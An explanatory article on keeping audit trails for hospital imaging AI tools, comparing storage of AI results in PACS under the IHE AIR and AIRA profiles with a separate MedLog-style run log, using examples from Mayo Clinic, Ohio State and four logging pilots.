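# Using medical image archives as an audit trail for imaging AI

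## How medical images are archived and what an AI tool adds

A picture archiving and communication system (PACS) is the computer system a hospital uses to store, find and display medical images, such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Staff check a scan's details before it enters the PACS, which then keeps the scan for years together with information that identifies the patient, the examination and the machine.

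Many hospitals now also run artificial intelligence (AI) tools on the same images, for example to outline an organ or flag a suspected bleed. When such a tool goes wrong, someone has to work out what it received and what it returned. That requires an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened and who or what did it. The imaging archive is an obvious place to look for one because it already holds the scans and people already check what goes into it. Proposals differ on whether the record belongs in the archive or in a separate log, and on how much of the AI's output to keep.

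### From film jackets to digital files

Before PACS, hospitals kept scans as sheets of film in jackets, which clerks looked after. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *From Films to Digital, The Evolution of Imaging Records* (2021) describes how one hospital kept recent films in a holding area for up to a month, then in a basement vault for two to three years, then off site until the seven-year retention period ran out. Films often went missing on the wards, and one clerk became known for finding them under mattresses. In 1965 the vault flooded, and the films stuck together as they dried. Students soaked them in a fish tank and put them through the processors one at a time.

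Film could also disappear before anyone reported on it. At Elmhurst Hospital Center in New York, films travelled with patients or left with doctors, and a quarter of examinations never got a formal report, according to AuntMinnie's *Swift move to filmless radiology can pay dividends*.

In *A Comparison of Case Retrieval Times*, Horii, Levine and colleagues (1992) compared film with an early PACS at Georgetown University Hospital. They picked 70 ultrasound and CT cases at random from the department's log books and tried to retrieve each one from both systems. For cases up to six months old, they failed to find 10% on film and 5% on the PACS. For cases more than a year old, the figures were 40% and 30%, though that group included only ten cases.

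Films and PACS studies went missing for different reasons. The missing films had certainly existed, and presumably someone had misfiled them or kept them without signing them out. The missing PACS studies had almost certainly never reached the archive. Technologists had not captured them, and for CT this happened mostly at weekends and on evening shifts. Horii and colleagues could not have found this gap from the PACS alone. They found it because they started from the log books, a separate list of what the department had done.

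### One scan, from order to report

A scan begins with a doctor's order, which has an accession number that later links the images to it. The scanner fetches a list of scheduled examinations, called the modality worklist, and the technologist picks the patient from it. *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* explains that the list supplies the patient's name, record number, date of birth, sex and procedure, so nobody has to type them in.

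Typing in these details had often produced errors. Lattner, Good and colleagues (1994), in *Data entry issues in the PACS environment*, checked 2,550 cases from 15 imaging devices and found 195 (7.6%) with mismatches that someone had to resolve by hand: misspellings, wrong identification numbers and half-completed entries for trauma patients. *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* draws the general lesson from those years that hospitals do better to attach such details during the procedure than to add them afterwards.

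The scanner writes its images as DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) objects, the standard format for medical images. A DICOM object is a file that holds an image or other result as part of a list of attributes, including the patient's identity, the machine that made the image, the slice thickness and the pixels themselves. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* sets out what a scanner should be able to capture with each study, including the date and time, the institution, the station name and the compression method.

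Each object has its own unique identifier, plus identifiers for its series (one set of images, such as a single pass of the scanner) and for the whole study, so an investigator can point to one exact slice among thousands. The radiologist's report is usually stored separately, in the radiology information system, and the accession number links it to the images.

Images first go through a quality checkpoint, a step at which a person or program checks an item before the hospital files it or releases it for clinical use. Staff confirm that the patient and study details match the order, and they check the image itself. For ordinary X-rays, *AAPM task group report 305* (Little, Reiser and colleagues, 2023) describes how the technologist checks that the right anatomy is in view, the positioning is correct, no artifacts spoil the image, and the left and right markers are in the right place. If the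 image fails, the technologist rejects it and takes another. Images that pass go to the archive, and a radiologist opens them at a reading workstation, compares them with earlier scans and dictates a report.

This checkpoint works well enough for its purpose, but it leaves gaps in an audit trail. Images the technologist rejects usually never reach the archive, and the radiologist does not learn how many attempts the technologist made. In most of the studies of flat-panel digital X-ray that Little and colleagues review, the reject rate was 11% to 13%. They also cite one study in which 93.1% of the rejected chest X-rays contained enough information for a diagnosis.

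The checkpoint also cannot reliably catch a label that is consistent but false. If the technologist scans one patient under another's name, every field agrees with the order. Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024), in *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, warn that such images can remain unnoticed in the archive until they affect someone's care, and cite a misfiling rate of 0.075% for X-rays at one hospital. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* reports a much lower rate at a large academic centre, with 67 wrong-patient errors in 1.7 million examinations. That figure is a minimum because it includes only the errors that were discovered.

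Staff edit imaging archives, mostly for good reasons such as correcting errors they find. Knox reports in *Check before you send* that one Australian health service corrects hundreds of imaging errors each year after the images have reached PACS. Northern Light Health's *Enterprise Imaging (EI) Quality Control (QC)* (2024), a set of staff instructions from an American hospital system, covers merging studies that belong to one patient, splitting a study that mixes two patients, and dividing one study among several procedures. Ordinary staff there have to file a request to get an examination deleted, but in the workflow that Little and colleagues describe, PACS "super-users" can delete images directly.

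Nobody at the checkpoint verifies that a diagnosis is right. A similar check on AI output could confirm that a result belongs to the right patient and scan, but not that the result is correct.

### The same path with an AI tool

The simplest arrangement adds one branch to the path. *Integrating AI into Radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2019) describes this arrangement at Ohio State University for a tool that looks for brain metastases on MRI. A router, a program that forwards images according to rules, sends the study to the archive as before. It also sends the AI system the one series the tool needs, a particular contrast-enhanced scan. The tool marks the suspected tumours and returns a DICOM object that the radiologist can overlay on the original images.

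During research, Ohio State stored that object in a separate archive that only a limited group could open. In production, it stored the object in the main PACS, where it became part of the patient record, the legal record of a patient's care. The same file could therefore have a different legal standing depending on where it was stored.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger operation at Mayo Clinic, with 17 tools built in-house and more than 10,000 runs a week. A run is one attempt to apply a model to a study, whether or not it succeeds. A program detects each new study, reads its DICOM attributes and selects the tools that apply. It sends the location of the images and the settings to a computing cluster. When the job finishes, the program packages the output as an AI result object, a DICOM object holding a finding, an outline or a measurement, and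 sends it to PACS or another system.

The next step varies by tool. For four of the 17, radiologists open the output in a special viewer and press accept, rework or reject. This is the closest step on this path to the old quality checkpoint, and most of the tools do not have it. Accepted results go to the archive, and the radiologist can put the measurements into the report, labelled as AI-generated. For another four tools, imaging specialists correct the tool's outlines before a clinician inspects them. Staff also look at the output of the remaining nine, but no system records a formal response.

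Images can also fail to reach the AI tool, because the routing rules depend on labels that people can change. At Mayo, weekly runs of a tool that maps nerve fibres in the brain dropped to zero because the description of the MRI series had changed and no longer matched the rules. The model was working and no run had failed. The team noticed the problem from a weekly email of run counts.

### Why hospitals monitor their tools

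In post-deployment monitoring, a hospital checks whether an AI tool still works safely after it enters clinical use. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written for five radiology societies, tells hospitals to expect a fixed model to get worse over time because scanners, scanning protocols and patients change. A change over time in a model's inputs or performance is called drift. The paper calls for re-evaluation at least once a year, or sooner if the inputs shift, and for a systematic review of cases the tool never processed.

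Mayo saw clear drift in a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck. A new type of CT scanner produced larger images and thinner slices than the tool could handle, and jobs often ran for over an hour before failing with no output. Specialists then had to draw the arteries from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one by one, and each looked like a separate problem. The team found the pattern only when it pooled a year of runs and compared the scans on which the tool had failed with the rest.

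The way people use a tool can also drift. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. They tracked the input images, the tools' findings and how often readers accepted those findings. Agreement stayed flat over three months at one site but rose at the other, where Luis and colleagues suspect automation bias, a growing habit of accepting the AI's output. This also limits concordance, the agreement between the AI output and the radiologist's report, as a measure, because both can be wrong together and a rising figure may mean a better tool or a less careful reader. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted one site's data too late, so two of the three analyses exist for only the other site.

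The manufacturer has a separate duty, which regulators call post-market surveillance, to monitor the product wherever customers use it. This surveillance relies heavily on reports of harm or malfunction. Brady and colleagues cite guidance from the British regulator that a manufacturer should report, for example, a tool's failure to identify signs of acute stroke on a brain scan. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes such reporting as probably insufficient on its own, because people seldom report faults in medical devices. A manufacturer can compare many hospitals, but it may need a hospital's help to see that hospital's scanner settings or radiology reports. The hospital is much better placed to notice if a tool starts to fail on one scanner after a software upgrade.

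### Six questions for any record

Monitoring an AI tool and investigating a single error both depend on the records the hospital has kept. A complete record would cover every eligible study and every run of the tool, including the input, version, settings, output and clinical response. Readers can use six questions to judge how close a proposal comes to such a record.

1. Which studies did the hospital send to the tool? The answer has to include eligible studies that never went. Otherwise a broken routing rule looks like a quiet week.
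2. What did the model receive? Often this is one or two series out of a whole study, and software may resize or crop the images first. The study in the archive is not necessarily the input.
3. Which model version and settings ran? A model version is the exact weights, code and settings that produced an output. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening tool whose update changed the share of women recalled for more tests so much that its users had to reset the decision threshold.
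4. What did the model return? For a failed run the answer is an error or nothing at all, and an investigator needs to know that as well.
5. What did the clinician see, and what did they do about it? This is harder than it sounds. Mayo's radiologists can read and use a result without pressing any button. One new user, who wanted the results of a kidney-stone tool, repeatedly pressed buttons for a body-composition tool by mistake.
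6. Has anyone changed any of this since? Routine corrections alone make the question necessary. A tamper-evident record is one in which a later change or deletion can be detected, even if nothing prevents it.

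## The case for keeping AI results in the imaging archive

The simplest proposal is to file each AI result beside the scan it describes, in an archive that already identifies patients, controls access and keeps data for years. If an AI tool returns its output as a DICOM object, the hospital can store and find that object with the equipment and staff it already has. Someone investigating an error five years later can find the tool's output in the study.

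The AI vendor's own system is often a poor place to look for past results. Draft guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, describes AI platforms that store a hospital's images temporarily and then delete them. The archive may then be the only place that still holds the scan and the result together. Results in a standard format should also remain readable after the hospital stops using the tool that made them.

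Another argument for using the archive is that the staff who run it may be well suited to overseeing AI. Keen, in *The “watchdogs” of AI radiology tools*, reports a 2024 lecture by the radiologist Raym Geis, who thinks PACS administrators are the best people to watch over imaging AI because they already install, monitor, repair and roll back software. Geis added that they would need demanding new skills and that monitoring is expensive. His argument is a good reason to put PACS administrators in charge, but they could run a separate log just as well.

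A stronger reason to keep results in the archive is that clinicians and other software use them there. A reporting program can copy a stored measurement into a draft report, and a database can compare it with last year's. Somebody will therefore probably notice if results stop arriving, which is less certain with a log that nobody opens until something has gone wrong.

### How AIR encodes a result

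Much of this depends on the format. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) is a standards body that writes profiles, which specify how products should use existing standards such as DICOM for a particular task. Its *AI Results (AIR)* profile (2022) covers storing, retrieving and displaying image analysis results.

There are too many AI tools for the makers of image viewers to write display software for each one. AIR therefore breaks results down into a few building blocks, which IHE calls primitives. A tool has to support only the ones it needs, but a viewer has to support them all. IHE's *AI Results*, a short summary of the profile, gives examples of each:

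| Building block | Example |
|---|---|
| Qualitative finding | A collapsed lung is present |
| Measurement | A nodule in the adrenal gland is 52 mm long |
| Location | A blood clot lies at a given point in three dimensions |
| Segmentation (an outline) | The surface of a lung nodule |
| Parametric map (a value for each pixel) | A map of the areas that most influenced a pneumonia result |
| Tracking identifier | A label that follows one tumour from scan to scan |
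| Image reference | The best view of a brain haemorrhage |

Findings and measurements go into a DICOM structured report, which is made of coded entries that each pair a concept with a value. For a clot in the lung, the concept is "Finding" and the value is "Pulmonary embolism". Both have codes from published vocabularies, so software can recognise them whatever words the vendor prefers. An outline usually goes into a segmentation object, which labels the pixels that belong to a structure. The report can refer to that outline, linking a nodule's diameter to its contour.

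A tool that looks for a clot and finds none should still record that result, so that an auditor can distinguish it from a tool that never ran. IHE considered encoding a negative result as the finding "Pulmonary embolism" followed by a modifier meaning "absent". It chose the concept "Clinical finding not suspected" instead, because software that overlooked the modifier would read the result as positive.

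AIR creates no result object for a run that fails or never starts. IHE treats these events as workflow information that should stay out of the patient's record, and the workflow entries that record them usually disappear soon after the task ends. If a study in the archive has no AI result, an investigator cannot tell from the archive alone whether the tool crashed, skipped the study or never received it.

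AIR also leaves the tool's confidence largely unstandardised. Not all models can estimate the confidence of their results, and IHE found no agreed meaning for terms such as "certainty". A model may also return nothing below an internal threshold, so the stored result may hold no record of a tumour that scored just under it.

AI tools can produce too many results for a radiologist to review easily. In one of IHE's examples, a lung-screening tool and a pneumonia tool together produce 43 items for one chest CT, most of them details of eight nodules. In AIR, an object called the result tree arranges these items in layers. The radiologist first sees an overall lung-cancer screening category and "pneumonia present", and can then open the details.

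### Why a screenshot is a weaker record

Many tools return a screenshot, which DICOM calls a secondary capture, with their marks and text burned into the pixels of a new image. If the 52 mm adrenal nodule from the table is in a structured report instead, a program can read the number, the unit and the organ. It can then list every adrenal nodule over 50 mm that the tool reported last year, or compare the tool's measurements with the radiologists'. A person can read the "52" in a screenshot, but an ordinary database search can't find it because it is stored only as pixels.

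IHE left screenshots out of AIR for this reason. The committee also recorded the counterargument that almost any viewer can show a screenshot and that a new tool needs little integration work to produce one. That convenience probably explains why screenshots remain common.

Screenshots also cause trouble during reading. The Royal College of Radiologists points out that a trainee can switch off a structured overlay, form an independent opinion and then switch it back on. The marks on a screenshot are permanent, so the trainee cannot "unsee" them.

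AIR, though, leaves many details of presentation to the maker of the viewer, so the same structured result could look different after a software upgrade. A screenshot is useful to an investigator because it preserves the picture as the tool drew it, although it does not establish that anyone looked at it.

### How AIRA adds a quality checkpoint

AIR has no method for recording whether a radiologist agreed with a result. IHE's committee marked that question "Out of Scope (but really important)" and later returned to it in *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), which sets out how to record the review of an AI result and what should happen to the result afterwards. IHE published AIRA in June 2025 for trial implementation, so vendors can build and test it, but IHE may still change it.

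AIRA is in effect a quality checkpoint for AI output. It differs from the technologist's check on a new X-ray in its timing, because the AI result is already in the archive when the review begins. The review goes like this:

1. The review software fetches the scan and the AI result from the archive.
2. A reviewer, who may be a person or a program, accepts, modifies or rejects each finding and can add findings that the tool missed. If the answer is unclear, the reviewer can mark a finding "unable to assess", and a finding that nobody has checked has the status "unassessed".
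3. The software creates a corrected object in the same format as the original. By default it contains only the accepted, modified and added findings.
4. The software creates a status object, which lists the decision on every finding and identifies the reviewer.
5. The software sends the archive a rejection note, a small DICOM object that marks the original result as rejected. The archive then leaves the original out of its answers to ordinary searches.

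The archive hides the original result but keeps it. A second network address gives access to hidden objects, and the hospital decides which viewers and users may connect to it. Quality staff can therefore study the tool's mistakes without a surgeon opening one by accident. Rejected X-rays, by contrast, usually never reach the archive.

The status object also records whether the decisions were based on one person's judgement, several people's judgement, or an automatic comparison with the radiologist's report. An analyst may want to count the automatic comparisons separately because they measure only agreement with the report.

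### A worked example

IHE's first example starts with a structured report of three findings. The reviewer rejects one, accepts one, modifies one and adds a fourth. Suppose the findings are lung nodules. The reviewer rejects nodule A because it is really a blood vessel, accepts B because it is correct, modifies C because it is real but the tool measured it wrongly, and adds D because the tool missed it.

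| Object | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Scan images | In the archive | Unchanged |
| Original AI result | Visible, contains A, B and C | Hidden, still contains A, B and C |
| Corrected AI result | Does not exist | Visible, contains B, the corrected C and D |
| Status object | Does not exist | Lists A as rejected, B as accepted, C as modified and D as added |
| Rejection note | Does not exist | Points to the original AI result |

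One AI result has become four objects. In the status object, the entry for A points to the hidden original, because A no longer appears anywhere else. The entries for B, C and D point to the corrected result.

Each finding keeps its identifier from one version to the next, so an investigator can find the tool's original measurement of C by looking up the same identifier in the hidden original. The status object records that C changed, but not the old or new value. Its template also has no field for a reason, so it cannot record that A was a blood vessel. The hidden original is essential because it is the only one of the four objects that contains what the model returned for A and C.

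IHE works through four other cases, and the objects differ each time:

- If a structured report has a single finding and the reviewer accepts it, the software still makes a new copy, because it has to change a flag in the file to "verified". It then hides the original.
- If the reviewer accepts a screenshot, the software adds only a status object, and the screenshot stays where it is.
- If the reviewer rejects every finding in a report, the software hides the report and creates no replacement.
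- If the reviewer draws a completely new outline, the software stores it as a new object and lists it as added.

The "verified" flag is reserved for human reviewers. The new object also carries the reviewer's name, and IHE holds that person responsible for every finding in it, regardless of who or what first produced it. The committee notes that this may change, "maybe not today but in the future", once AI is more mature and the law accepts the change.

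A second reviewer can revise the first review. The new reviewer's name then replaces the earlier one, and the new status object refers back to the old status object. The software can hide the old object in the same way as an AI result, so an investigator has to follow these references through the hidden objects to reconstruct the whole sequence. If two people review the same result at once and disagree, AIRA has no rule for settling the conflict.

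### What AIRA does not cover

AIRA applies only to results in DICOM objects, but AI findings often travel by other routes as well. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the text of each finding to also go to the radiology information system, in a message format called HL7, so that staff can use it to sort their worklists. If a reviewer rejects a suspected haemorrhage under AIRA, the archive hides it, but AIRA has no mechanism for correcting the copy in the radiology information system.

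When a screenshot shows three nodules and one is wrong, the reviewer cannot reject that one alone and has to judge the whole image. PDF documents and parametric maps have the same problem. Structured reports can have it too, because DICOM does not require a tool to give each finding its own identifier. When identifiers are missing, IHE recommends that the review software first make a copy with them added.

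AIRA also has no rules for deciding whether a finding is correct. If an outline is two millimetres off, one radiologist may accept it and another may modify it, and both will have followed the profile. IHE warns that the reviews are of limited use for retraining a model without further checks on their quality.

AIRA also does not specify who may see a result before anyone has reviewed it. IHE leaves that choice to the hospital, which might block access outside the radiology department except in emergencies.

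### When the reviews can measure performance

A hospital that collects these reviews will want to calculate how well a tool performs, but radiologists review results for different purposes. A radiologist writing a report marks the findings that belong in it and may ignore the rest, some of which are wrong and others correct but unimportant. IHE therefore says that the accepted findings from routine reporting are of limited use for statistics. To measure performance, reviewers have to record every rejected, modified and missed finding, and the remaining findings must count as accepted or impossible to assess.

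One common measure of an AI tool is positive predictive value, the share of its findings that are real. IHE counts accepted and modified findings as real and rejected ones as false, so the tool in the nodule example scores 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%. If a busy radiologist accepts B, corrects C and adds D but ignores A instead of rejecting it, no false finding is recorded and the same calculation gives 100%.

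IHE also proposes two figures that a hospital could follow over time as an alarm:

- prevalence of correct results = accepted ÷ (accepted + modified)
- prevalence of incorrect results = (rejected + modified + added) ÷ (accepted + modified)

For the four nodules, the first figure is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, and the second is 3 ÷ 2, or 150%. The second figure is not the share of results that are wrong, because it includes rejected and added findings in the numerator but not the denominator. A rise in it from month to month can still be a useful warning. But if reviewers rejected everything a tool found, both formulas would divide by zero. A hospital would do better to track the number of each type of decision alongside these figures.

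A high rejection rate needs investigation because it can have several causes. IHE's list includes poor images, use of the tool on the wrong kind of patient or scan, drift, and gaps in staff training. The review records can help investigators decide where to look first, but they do not identify the cause.

Asking radiologists to record a decision on every finding also takes their time. That would conflict with the first standard in the Royal College of Radiologists' draft, which is that AI should fit into reporting without adding to radiologists' burden. A hospital could ask for complete reviews on a sample of cases, which would give accurate statistics for the sample but leave the rest of the record incomplete.

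### What the Royal College of Radiologists advises

The Royal College of Radiologists supports putting AI results in the archive. Its *Integrating artificial intelligence with the radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* (2021) requires AI findings to reach the PACS in DICOM format and the analysis to be there before a radiologist starts reading. The second edition keeps both requirements but appears to be unfinished. The text is a consultation draft from 2026, and in August 2026 the College's website still listed the 2021 edition, which had been due for review in 2025.

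In the draft, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers structured reports and segmentation objects for marks on the image, but calls screenshots "currently acceptable". It also accepts two older DICOM methods for drawing marks that the viewer can switch on and off. It requires findings in words to go to the archive as a structured report.

It also asks for a declaration with every analysis. The declaration lists the abnormalities the tool looked for, with its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) for each one. The College would like the declaration as coded data inside the study, although it tolerates a PDF for now. If a head CT tool missed a skull fracture, an investigator could learn from the declaration whether the tool was supposed to look for fractures.

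### How far hospitals have adopted the standards

Adoption seems to be partial for AIR and early for AIRA. AIR had a trial version in 2020, and IHE still listed it as a trial implementation in May 2026. AIRA has had the same status since its publication. Vendors can build products to a trial profile, but there seems to be no public count of the hospitals or products that follow either profile.

The other evidence is indirect. The Royal College of Radiologists writes in a draft that PACS and AI vendors are now adopting structured reports and segmentation objects, the formats AIR relies on. But the typical AI platform described in the same draft returns its result to the PACS as a screenshot. A tool can also produce structured reports without following AIR's rules for their content.

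A teleradiology provider in Germany was less hopeful in E-HEALTH-COM (2026). It said that real interoperability was still missing and that AI results often arrive in a form that software cannot process further. This is one company's view, but the company serves about 140 hospitals and has to connect to them.

People who work on the AIR and AIRA profiles have begun to show how the two fit together. Kämmerer (2025) assigned the profiles' roles to the PACS, the AI tool and a separate workstation for quality staff. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) placed both profiles in a complete reporting workflow. Both papers present designs and do not include data on how many hospitals have installed such a system.

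For now, a hospital that wants this kind of record should check whether each tool's output is structured and gives each finding its own identifier, and whether the archive can hide an object and still return it on request.

### What storage costs

There seems to be no published figure for what a hospital pays to store AI results. Dikici and colleagues warned in 2020 that results could take up large amounts of space in a production archive, but they did not estimate the cost.

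The space depends mostly on the format, and some rough arithmetic gives the scale. A chest CT with 300 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel, takes about 157 megabytes before compression. The results might add:

| Form of result | Approximate size before compression |
|---|---|
| Structured report with a few findings | Usually well under 1 MB |
| One colour screenshot of 512 by 512 pixels | 0.8 MB |
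| Outline of one structure on every slice, one bit per pixel | 10 MB |
| Colour screenshot of every slice | 236 MB |
| Parametric map of every slice, four bytes per pixel | 315 MB |

Coded findings take up almost no space, while a full parametric map takes up twice as much as the scan. Compression would shrink most of these files, especially outlines. AIRA adds to the total because the archive keeps both the original and the corrected version. This hardly matters for a structured report, but it increases the storage for an outline from 10 megabytes to 20. Storage needs also multiply with the number of tools a hospital runs on each scan.

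IHE lets each hospital decide how long to keep results. It suggests considering whether anyone viewed the result, whether the hospital billed for it, how confident the tool was and what local law requires. Some professional guidance advises against storing results permanently. A hospital that needs to free up space but wants an audit trail should delete the hidden originals last because, although no clinician uses them, they contain the tool's mistakes.

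## The case for a separate log of every model run

An archive that follows AIR holds no result for a run that fails, so a hospital that wants to track failures has to record them elsewhere. One option is a run log, kept outside the imaging archive, with one entry for each run. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose MedLog, a common format for such logs intended for every kind of medical AI. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it.

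The idea for a separate log comes from syslog, the standard computer event log. A router, a mail server and a database may come from three manufacturers, but each can send short messages in the same format to one central server. Each message records the time, the machine, the program and a description of the event. When something breaks, an administrator can read the messages in order and work out which machine failed first.

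Hospitals' electronic record systems already log who opened which patient record and when, but these logs do not capture the use of AI models. Noori and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for logging that use. A hospital with a dozen AI tools from different vendors may have a log in a different layout for each, or no log at all for some of them.

### The nine fields of a MedLog record

Each MedLog record describes one call to a model and has nine fields. The last column of the table shows an invented run of a tool that looks for lung nodules on CT.

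| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, server, record identifier and version of the MedLog format | Record 4471, started at 02:14 |
| Model instance | The model and its version, with links to its documentation | Nodule detector, version 3.2 |
| User identity | The person or program that started the run | The hospital's routing program |
| Target identity | The patient or other subject of the output | The patient's hospital number |
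| Inputs | The data the model received, or a pointer to them | The identifier of one CT series |
| Internal artifacts | Intermediate material, such as confidence scores | A spot in the right lung that scored 0.46 |
| Outputs | Whatever the tool produced for people to read | "No nodule found" |
| Outcomes | Later treatment or test results | A biopsy eight months later finds cancer |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | "Missed nodule, right upper lobe" |

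An archive that follows AIR might contain only the seventh row of this example. The sixth row would help an investigator most, because it shows that the model detected the spot and scored it just below the tool's threshold. But MedLog makes that field optional, so a hospital can fill it for every run, for a random sample, or only for runs that look risky.

Some tools call several models in turn, for example one to outline the lungs and another to search them. Each call gets its own record, and a shared run identifier links the records.

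### How messages build up a record

Nobody could fill in all nine fields at once, since the biopsy comes months after the scan. The software therefore sends the record in pieces to a collector, a program that receives and stores them:

1. When the model starts, the first message supplies the header, model, user, target and inputs. It also creates the record's identifier.
2. When the model finishes, another message with the same identifier adds the outputs and any internal artifacts.
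3. Later messages add outcomes and feedback as they become available.

If the tool crashes between the first two steps, the log still holds a record with five fields and no output. From this record, an investigator can tell which scan the tool was working on, when it started and which version was running. But an incomplete record is ambiguous, because the tool may have finished and the second message been lost. An explicit error message would confirm that the tool had failed.

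A model run that never starts sends no first message, so a MedLog system would have had no record of the scans that never reached Mayo Clinic's nerve-fibre tool. Somebody would still have had to notice that they were missing.

Hospitals can add this kind of logging without rebuilding their tools. Noori and colleagues suggest placing a program between the model and whatever calls it, to copy the details of each request and reply into the log. For a commercial tool, this would capture the input and output, but probably not the internal scores unless the vendor released them.

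### Four pilots, none of them in radiology

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog with four AI models in three countries.

| Place | Task of the model | Duration | Patients | Records | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 | Risk scores fell as laboratory results got older |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Detect worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
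| San Diego | Answer questions for sepsis quality reports | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers agreed less often when the question needed interpretation |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Predictions got worse in severe weather |

The Bern pilot is the best argument for logging inputs as well as outputs. Its model recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to associate recent tests with higher risk, because doctors order tests when they are worried. A doctor who saw the score fall might have felt reassured when it had fallen only because the patient was overdue for a test.

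The model's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one. They had excluded the times when key measurements were missing, which is when the problem appears. A log of alarms alone would not have revealed it either, because the model failed by not raising alarms.

Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. In the same records, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

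In New York, the log covered a model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic records. The model was modestly able to rank patients by their risk of missing an appointment, scoring 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score dropped by up to 0.084 during severe weather. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records were for evening appointments, so a random 1% sample would have contained about 21 of them, too few to draw firm conclusions.

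The San Diego pilot recorded every call to a language model that read patients' notes. The model answered each question several times, and on average 95.4% of the pairs of answers matched, but only 86.4% matched when the model had to decide whether a patient had an infection. These figures measure only consistency, since a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

These results show that analysts can find real faults in such records, including faults that earlier testing missed. None of the pilots used a radiology model or any model that took a scan as input. Each site also adapted the format to its own systems, so the pilots do not show that hospitals could pool their logs without further work.

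### What the tetanus log left out

In Ho Chi Minh City, patients wore a pulse sensor, and a laptop in the hospital ran the model on three- to five-minute stretches of the signal. The system created a MedLog record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus crossed 50%. It then also alerted a study doctor, who was not treating the patient.

Every record in this log is therefore an alert. If the model gave a patient a score of 49% an hour before a crisis, the log has no entry for it, and the gap looks the same as one left by a sensor that had slipped off. For one patient, the researchers compared the pulse signal during alerts with 845 stretches of signal from periods without alerts, but the log has no model scores for those periods.

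A radiology department could easily make the same choice and log only the scans its tool flags. Suppose the tool reads 1,000 head CTs, of which 50 show a bleed, and flags 60 scans, 40 of them correctly. From the log, the department can calculate that 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, of the flags were correct. It cannot calculate that the tool caught 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the bleeds, because the ten it missed are among the 940 scans with no entry.

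Saving storage space is a weak reason for such a threshold. If the stretches of signal did not overlap, one tetanus patient would produce at most 480 scores a day, which would take up a few kilobytes. The log could have kept every score and recorded full details only for alerts.

### Pointers instead of copies

Scans are far too large to copy into a log. If a hospital made 10,000 runs a week, as Mayo does, and each used a chest CT of 157 megabytes, the copies would add about 1.6 terabytes a week. For large inputs such as images, MedLog instead stores a pointer, an identifier for retrieving the data later. For a CT series, this could be the DICOM identifier, which has at most 64 characters.

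A log that stores pointers to scans depends on the archive. If staff delete a scan, the log still proves that a run took place, but nobody can check what the model received. If staff split the study or correct its details, the pointer may lead to a different file from the one the tool opened, or to nothing. Noori and colleagues suggest references calculated from a file's content, which would reveal any change because they would stop matching, but could not restore the original.

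The pilot in Bern worked similarly, though its inputs were only numbers. Each record pointed to cells in the hospital's database, so the team could add logging with few changes to the running system.

Pointers also make drift harder to spot, because an analyst has to fetch the inputs before comparing them. Noori and colleagues describe how Clalit, an Israeli health service, monitored the inputs to a model of hospital admissions. In mid-2023 the monitoring detected a shift in one blood test, which investigators traced to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted in March. A log containing only pointers would not have included the values that revealed the shift.

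For scans, a sensible compromise is to store the pointer with a few details, such as the scanner model and slice thickness. Cook and colleagues use such details at Mayo, where the monitoring software raises an alert if a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

### Access, retention and blind spots

Noori and colleagues estimate that, even with pointers, a MedLog system would need gigabytes to terabytes a day per hospital, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. Standard syslog sends messages unencrypted, which would be unacceptable for records that name patients.

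Hospitals already apply most of the proposed safeguards to health records, including encryption, access based on job role, and a record of who has read the log. Coded identifiers can replace patients' names. Noori and colleagues also want to keep MedLog outside the legal patient record, though that separation may not hold in law. Any output that affects care would stay in the patient record, and the log would only point to it.

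Vendors may resist because someone with a large collection of a model's inputs and outputs could train an imitation of the model, or work out whether a particular patient was in its training data. Clinicians may object too, because the log records what they did after seeing each result. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in the body that governs the log.

A hospital could record every detail during a pilot and after each update, then switch to samples, and keep summaries for longer than the detailed records. Retention law may narrow these choices. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that sampling by risk favours cases that already look unusual, so a slow decline in performance on routine cases may go unseen. Keeping a short record of every run and sampling only the detail would avoid most of that problem.

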